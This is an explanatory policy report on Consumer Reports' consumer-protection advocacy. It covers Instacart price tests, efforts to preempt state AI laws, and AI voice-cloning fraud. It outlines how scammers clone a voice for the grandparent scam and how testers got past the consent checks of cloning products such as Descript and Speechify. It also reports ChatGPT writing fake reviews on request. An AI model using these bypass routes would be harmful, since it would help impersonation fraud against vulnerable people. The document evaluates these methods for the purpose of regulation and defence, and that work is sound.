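The report puts the average gap at about 7 percent and estimates that this could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That is 7 percent of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. The estimate is too high for most people because it compares a family that always gets the highest total with one that always gets the lowest, and assumes that both buy all their groceries on Instacart. The gaps in the table also average closer to 6 percent, which would lower the figure to about $1,100.

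The researchers found no meaningful link between who paid more and age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart. The study is therefore not proof of surveillance pricing, which means using data about people to set different prices for them. The results are consistent with Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal data in the tests. They don't prove that statement, because the sample was small and the researchers did not collect shopping histories for the Safeway tests. Instacart also acknowledged that food brands may use data on behavior to decide who gets discounts.

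Instacart said that the tests were limited and short, that most customers saw the standard price, and that retailers had long run similar tests in physical stores. It said only 10 retail partners took part. Target wasn't one of them, but Instacart had copied Target's public prices and was testing how much to add to cover its own costs.

### The case against Instacart

Brookman was not one of the study's four authors, but he and Gedye later wrote to the FTC on behalf of Consumer Reports (2025), in a letter dated December 16 and copied to state attorneys general. They asked for an investigation and made three legal arguments.

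The letter's narrowest argument concerned fake discounts. All the volunteers at a Seattle Safeway saw saltine crackers on sale for $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69, depending on the shopper. FTC regulations prohibit invented original prices. The letter conceded that all three could technically be genuine, but it's hard to see how the same crackers could have three regular prices at once.

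Brookman and Gedye also argued that hiding the price differences could be deceptive, because shoppers reasonably assume that everyone sees the same price and knowing otherwise might affect their choices. This argument would apply however Instacart sorted people, even if it assigned prices at random.

Their unfairness argument is less certain. Shoppers can't avoid a markup they don't know about, and secret prices make it harder to compare stores. But if the tests really were short and random, a shopper who paid extra for eggs one week might have saved on cereal the next, and the injury to any one household could be small. In the letter, they acknowledged that some people benefit from lower prices and asked the FTC to weigh this.

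On December 22, less than two weeks after the study came out, Instacart said it would end retailers' price tests on its platform. It kept tests of promotions and discounts, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Five days earlier, Reuters had reported an FTC investigation, which the agency would not confirm. Instacart's $60 million settlement with the FTC that same week was about delivery fees and subscriptions, not the price tests.

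On January 8, 2026, the New York Attorney General's office, where Brookman once worked, asked Instacart for information about its dealings with 14 retailers and brands, and said the company's pricing disclosures were hard to find. A state law in force since November 2025 requires companies to tell shoppers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. In March, the House Oversight Committee (2026) opened an investigation into surveillance pricing and wrote to Instacart, Uber, Lyft, Expedia and Booking Holdings. It was still investigating in September.

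On August 19 the FTC proposed an enforcement policy that resembles part of the December letter. According to a House Oversight Committee letter to the agency, the policy means a company may be violating Section 5 if it uses shoppers' personal data to set a price without clearly saying so, when shoppers reasonably expect the price not to depend on that data. The comment period closed on September 18.

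Both the New York law and the FTC proposal apply when a company uses personal data. If Instacart has described its tests accurately, neither would clearly cover them. Brookman and Gedye's deception argument would still apply, because it depends on what shoppers believe rather than on how a price was set.

Gedye called the FTC proposal encouraging but said shoppers shouldn't have to read a disclosure for every item, and she asked for a ban, according to IAPP's *FTC proposes enforcement policy on personalized pricing tools*. Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey have already banned companies from personalizing prices. Her objection is essentially the argument for data minimization again, since a notice leaves the work to the shopper. New York's notice doesn't even have to include whether the data raised or lowered the price.

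### Should Congress override state AI laws?

Many of the rules that Brookman's team supported were state laws. A provision that House Republicans put in a budget bill in May 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years.

In his testimony that month, Brookman said the states had led on technology while Congress failed to act. He said the provision would undo existing protections, put nothing in their place and stop states from writing new ones. He also rejected the complaint that state laws formed a contradictory "patchwork", saying that states had passed relatively few laws specifically about AI and that these dealt with real harms such as deepfakes and unfair automated decisions.

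Supporters of federal preemption want companies to face one predictable set of rules. In Americans for Prosperity's letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily while it works out a lasting national framework. The coalition warned that fragmented regulation threatens national security.

Brookman's point about numbers is his weakest. According to the same testimony, more than half the states had banned AI-generated pornography made without the subject's consent, and the number of state AI laws was likely to grow. A better reply is that many of these laws don't conflict. For example, a company that makes no such pornography complies with every state's ban. Laws like Colorado's are a harder case, because a developer could face different duties in each state for the same hiring software.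 That might justify a national rule for automated decisions, but a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no national replacement would leave job applicants with less protection.

The Senate removed the ban in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, as Consumer Reports noted in welcoming the result. Supporters of preemption have kept trying since then:

- In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to limit state regulation of AI. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Trump's Executive Order on AI Preemption* called it "unworkable".
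- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI safety laws, according to Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026), which opposed the idea.
- In May a coalition letter published by Tech Oversight (2026) urged Representative Lori Trahan, until then an ally, to abandon talks with Republican Jay Obernolte on a deal to preempt some state laws.
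- In June more than 130 groups opposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they said would bar states from regulating AI, as MLex's *Consumer groups warn against US Congress killing state AI enforcement* (2026) reported.
- In July EPIC (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw a policy statement suggesting that companies could violate federal consumer law by complying with state AI laws. EPIC argued that the agency has no power to preempt those laws.

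The groups that wrote in June said they would accept a national law if it set a minimum that states could exceed. Brookman had taken a similar position on data breach laws a decade earlier. It is unconfirmed whether the June bill has advanced or whether Colorado's law took effect in 2026 as planned.

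## AI scams, deepfakes and voice cloning, 2024 to 2026

Brookman set out his views on AI and fraud in two pieces of written testimony to the Senate. He gave the first, *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2024), to a Commerce subcommittee on November 19, 2024, and the second, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), to a Judiciary subcommittee on May 21, 2025. Much of the second repeats the first word for word, but Consumer Reports had tested some of the products he criticized between the two.

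Brookman began both testimonies with the benefits of AI. In 2024 his main evidence for them was a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT, which reported that AI had led to a 44 percent increase in new materials. MIT disowned the paper in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data. Brookman's arguments about fraud had never relied on it, and in his second testimony, later that month, he left it out and cited real-time translation, self-driving cars and better medical diagnosis instead.

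### What AI changes about fraud

Few of the scams Brookman described are new. In the "grandparent scam", someone phones an older person, pretends to be a grandchild who has crashed a car or landed in jail, and asks for money right away. The caller used to need a passable impression of the grandchild. Voice cloning, which makes an artificial copy of a person's voice from a recording, removes that difficulty:

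1. The scammer finds a clip of the grandchild speaking, perhaps in a social media video.
2. He uploads it to a cloning service.
3. He types what the grandchild should say, and the service produces the audio.
4. He plays it over the phone.

Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified alongside Brookman in 2024, said that about 20 seconds of audio was enough to clone a voice and that five seconds would soon be enough. The Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025), includes his remarks. By the second hearing, Brookman was also warning about software that swaps voices live, which lets a scammer answer questions.

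In February 2024 Consumer Reports asked people whether they had received calls like this. One member in Massachusetts, who had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence, fell for a call from someone posing as a nephew. Another, in New York, went to the bank for $5,000 and didn't believe the teller who said it was a scam. These stories show how convincing the calls can be, but they can't be used to estimate how common voice cloning is. People with a story to tell are more likely to respond, and a frightened grandparent can't tell a cloned voice from a good impression.

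AI also makes written fraud cheaper. Spear phishing, which is sending a fraudulent message tailored to one person, used to take time. Brookman cited research by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues in which freely available AI services cut the cost from $4.60 to 12 cents per message. At that price, a scammer can make money even if almost everyone ignores the messages.

Brookman presented data minimization as a partial defense against fraud because scammers need personal data to tailor their messages. He told the senators that California's registry listed about 600 data brokers, and that dozens of brokers could supply the names of a person's relatives. Farid also wanted a privacy law but doubted it would have helped much, since most people's data is already out and cloning a voice takes only one short recording. Their points concerned different parts of the scam, since a privacy law could make a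 person's relatives harder to find but couldn't hide a voice that person had posted online.

People told the FTC they had lost $2.7 billion to imposter scams in 2023, according to Brookman. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* puts the 2024 figure at nearly $3 billion, and the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at $3.5 billion. These totals cover all imposter scams, with or without AI, so they don't show how much of the increase AI caused. Rahul Sood of Pindrop, a company that sells fraud detection, told Axios in *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) that the scam was old but its pace and believability had "fundamentally changed". Pindrop benefits if people believe that, but the members' stories are consistent with his claim.

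### The voice-cloning study

In March 2025 Consumer Reports published an assessment by Grace Gedye, its AI policy analyst, of six voice-cloning products. The researchers used publicly available audio to try to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice with each product. All six companies offered their tools free or at low cost.

| Product | Check on the speaker's consent | Needed to open an account |
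|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | User states a legal right to the voice | More than a name and email |
| Speechify | User states a legal right to the voice | Name, email or both |
| PlayHT | User states a legal right to the voice | Name, email or both |
| Lovo | User states a legal right to the voice | Name, email or both |
| Descript | Spoken phrase | Name, email or both |
| Resemble AI | Spoken phrase | More than a name and email |

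The researchers easily made a clone with the first four, which required only a checkbox or something similar that wouldn't stop a scammer. Requiring a spoken phrase is better, but Consumer Reports found that users could easily get around Descript's version, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

Consumer Reports chose the six companies to represent a range of practices, so the four-out-of-six result is not an estimate for the whole market. The test also focused on whether the tools would clone an ordinary person's voice without permission. One of the four companies already blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*. That may help against fake celebrity endorsements, but it doesn't protect ordinary people.

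Consumer Reports recommended that companies:

- confirm the speaker's consent, for example with a recording of a unique script
- collect credit card details, so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to a customer
- put a hidden watermark in the audio and offer a tool that detects the company's own output
- block clones of celebrities, politicians and other influential people
- refuse to generate phrases common in scams, as well as sexual content
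- consider supervising the cloning themselves instead of selling a do-it-yourself product

The consent check would probably work best against the grandparent scam, since a clip from social media won't contain the required script. Watermarks won't help a person who hears the audio over an ordinary phone. Filtering phrases is hard because a line like "I've been in an accident" could also appear in an audiobook.

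### When is a toolmaker responsible?

Brookman argued that the FTC could already act against careless toolmakers under Section 5's unfairness test. New York's settlements with the adware advertisers had relied on a related idea, that a company can share responsibility for a deception it didn't carry out. He focused on tools because scammers are "a dime a dozen" and all over the world, he told the senators, but one case against the maker of a product many of them use can do a lot.

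His best precedent is Qchex, a service that let customers create checks drawn on any bank account without reasonable safeguards to ensure they controlled the account. The FTC sued, and in 2009 it announced that a court had permanently halted the operation and ordered the operators to give up their gains. As Brookman described the case, the unfair practice was the company's own failure to prevent a foreseeable abuse. New York lost to Direct Revenue when the judge refused to hold the company liable for its distributors, but under the Qchex theory the FTC doesn't have to treat the fraudster's acts as the company's.

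He also pointed to nearly a hundred FTC data security cases, in which companies had failed to stop outsiders from misusing their systems. Those cases differ from voice cloning scams because a hacker breaks into a system, while a scammer uses a cloning tool as its maker intended, to copy a voice. Qchex is a closer comparison because its fraudulent customers also used the product as designed.

Here is how the three parts of the test apply to Qchex and two AI products:

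| | Qchex | Voice cloner with only a checkbox | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial injury? | Yes: fraudsters could draw on other people's accounts | Yes, if scammers use it: victims send money to imposters | Yes for some uses, such as phishing |
| Can consumers avoid it? | No: account holders may never have heard of Qchex | Not easily: the clone sounds like the real person | Not easily: fake text looks like real text |
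| Do benefits outweigh the injury? | No: checking who controlled an account would have prevented serious harm | Probably not: a consent check costs little and leaves most good uses alone | Unclear: policing every kind of request is expensive and could block good uses |

Brookman did not want companies held liable for every crime that someone commits with their products. Under the third part of the test, he said, the FTC steps in only when a company skips a safeguard that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. He therefore asked more of companies that make narrow tools. The maker of a voice cloner knows roughly what abuse to expect and can design one check for it. OpenAI has to consider an enormous range of requests to ChatGPT, and any restriction might interfere with a useful one.

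General-purpose tools aren't exempt, though. Brookman reported that ChatGPT wrote all ten reviews when asked for ten fake five-star reviews of Ruta, a Ukrainian restaurant in Washington. He had a good case that OpenAI should at least refuse requests that include the word "fake", since doing so would have almost no downside. But a slightly smarter fraudster would ask for "sample" reviews, and OpenAI would have to guess their purpose. The test therefore works better on one safeguard at a time than on a whole product.

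### Is voice cloning mostly harmful?

Brookman's 2025 testimony contradicts itself on voice-cloning products. He wrote that they have "many legitimate uses", including audio editing, movie dubbing and narration. Later he grouped the companies Consumer Reports had tested with products "likely to be predominantly used for harm" and wrote that there were "limited positive use cases for these tools".

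The second passage was already in the 2024 testimony, which did not mention the legitimate uses. He may have added the new material without revising the old. At the 2024 hearing he was even more negative, suggesting that perhaps one use in 30 was legitimate, such as a voice actor licensing a voice or a person about to lose theirs. He offered no data for that number, and it is hard to believe for products that businesses buy for narration and dubbing.

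His legal argument still mostly holds. The FTC only needs to show that selling voice cloning without a consent check does more harm than good, not that voice cloning is useless. An audio editor can usually get the speaker to read a short script. The check would be a problem for someone who has lost their voice and wants to rebuild it from old recordings, but a company could review those requests by hand.

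Brookman's suggestion that such tools perhaps shouldn't be on the market at all is unconvincing, because it depends on how much good they do, and his own list of legitimate uses is evidence against it. A ban is much easier to defend for tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which he also told the senators might need to be banned outright. In 2025 he called such images and pornography by far the most common use of deepfake technology.

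### The Rytr case and its reversal

The FTC tried a version of this argument against Rytr, whose AI writing tools included one that produced detailed customer reviews from very little input. The agency sued in September 2024, alleging that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the tool's "likely only use" was to help deceive customers, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order*. Brookman and his colleagues filed a comment supporting the proposed settlement. In December, Rytr agreed to a consent order that banned it from offering any service for generating reviews.

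Two Republican commissioners dissented. Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman, objected to treating an AI tool as illegal merely because someone might misuse it. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, the dissenters also rejected the use of "means and instrumentalities" liability, which applies to companies that supply others with the means to deceive.

On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside its consent order against Rytr. It concluded that the facts in its own complaint did not show a violation of Section 5, and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order*. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had told the agency to look for orders like this. By then the five-member commission had two members, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, Broadband Breakfast reported in *FTC Vacates Consent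 Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Because Rytr had consented to the order, no court ruled on whether the facts in the complaint amounted to a violation.

Ferguson's objection has some merit. A happy customer could use the tool to draft an honest review, and a dishonest restaurant owner could get fake ones from ChatGPT anyway. But it is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to generate tens of thousands of reviews. Brookman also noted that Rytr's reviews contained invented details and anecdotes, which an honest customer would have to remove.

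A voice cloner would have a stronger defense than Rytr in one respect, because its product has more good uses than Rytr's review tool. But the FTC could ask for a consent check instead of a ban, which would burden innovation much less. The agency would still need evidence connecting a particular product to real victims, and most of the scams Brookman described come with no information about which tool the caller used. He did name ElevenLabs as the tool used to make the 2024 robocall in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay home, but that call deceived people about voting and didn't steal from consumers.

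Ferguson's FTC seems unlikely to bring such a case. State attorneys general could bring one, since Brookman's argument also applies to state consumer protection laws similar to Section 5.

### His other remedies

Brookman asked Congress to give the FTC more staff and stronger powers. The agency had 1,746 full-time staff in 1979, 1,292 by his November 2024 testimony and 1,221 by May 2025. They handle competition cases as well as consumer protection. The FTC usually can't fine a company for violating Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the law the agency had been using to recover consumers' money did not allow it to do so. Brookman told the senators that the FTC often couldn't even make a fraudster "just give the money back", whereas he had been able to seek penalties when he worked for an attorney general.

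These requests are sensible, and the one about recovering money had support from both parties. But they address a lack of capacity, and more lawyers wouldn't have kept the Rytr order in place, because the commissioners disagreed with its legal theory.

Brookman also wanted clearer duties for platforms that host scams. ProPublica had found videos on Meta's platforms in which fake versions of Trump and Biden offered cash handouts, and Brookman argued that platforms often profit from fraud through advertising or commissions. In written answers after the 2024 hearing, he said platforms probably already had a duty under Section 5 to look for fraudulent content and remove it. This looks optimistic because, as he acknowledged in his testimony, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act often protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

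He was more cautious in supporting labels on AI content. He favored both visible notices and hidden markers. A 2024 California law requires large AI companies to embed hidden markers, but only to offer users the option of a visible notice. He admitted criminals would leave off the notices, strip out the markers or switch to tools that don't add them. Some advocates oppose mandatory labels for this reason. Brookman thought the labels were still worth having because they would affect companies that obey the law, and honest creators could use the same technology to prove their content is real.

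In 2025 Brookman also asked for legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, as Sampath had in a paper on auditing algorithms. He wanted limits on non-disclosure agreements and possibly rewards for reporting wrongdoing.

In the same testimony he discussed the NO FAKES Act, a Senate bill that would prohibit digital replicas of people without their permission and require platforms to remove them on notice. Brookman liked the idea but had several objections:

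- Someone whose genuine video was taken down would have no procedure for contesting the removal.
- The penalty for a dishonest takedown request could be as low as $5,000, which a rich person might happily pay to get rid of an embarrassing clip.
- Toolmakers would escape responsibility in most cases, while the bill would also override many state laws.
- People might be tricked or pressured into signing away the rights to their own likeness.

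From Brookman's point of view, the exemption for toolmakers is the most serious of these, because it could rule out the approach he spent most of his testimony defending.

In the meantime, consumers have to protect themselves. When a senator asked Brookman for the most important thing policymakers could do for older people, he said it was, "sadly", education. He suggested that families agree on a safe word, such as "rutabaga", to use in an emergency. Consumer Reports also joined Take9, a campaign that tells people to pause for nine seconds before acting on an urgent request. Brookman said the campaign had reached more than 42 million people by May 2025, though we can't tell from that figure whether any of them avoided a scam. The safe word is probably the better idea, because it works no matter how convincing the cloned voice is.

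### Pressure on the voice-cloning companies

Consumer Reports later took the study to the FTC with a petition from more than 75,000 people and asked the agency to use Section 5 to investigate voice-cloning companies with weak safeguards. Gedye said the scams also threatened national security, because someone had impersonated Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

The Consumer Federation of America has taken the legal theory further. On July 27, 2026, it sent the FTC and the state attorneys general a draft complaint against Speechify, one of the four companies that had failed the 2025 test. UCLA law students prepared the complaint and tried the product, which now asked users to read a script before cloning a voice, much as Consumer Reports had recommended. But Speechify didn't check whether the recording matched the script, and users could skip the step by uploading an audio file.

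The students then used cloned and ready-made voices to read known scam scripts, including one in which a grandchild begs for $5,000 in bail. They also cloned Biden's voice from a speech and recreated the New Hampshire robocall. None of the company's safeguards stopped them.

They argue that Speechify's practices meet all three parts of the unfairness test. They also claim that presenting a script check that doesn't work is deceptive because people will assume it protects them, an argument Brookman hadn't needed for Qchex. They argue that Section 230 doesn't apply because Speechify creates the cloned audio instead of just hosting it.

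The students' complaint that fraudsters can use the service without leaving a trace is less convincing. Speechify advertises cloning in a $19-a-month plan, so some fraudsters presumably leave payment details, although the students say users can get around the company's paywalls. The evidence about the script check is much stronger, and any regulator could repeat the test in an afternoon.
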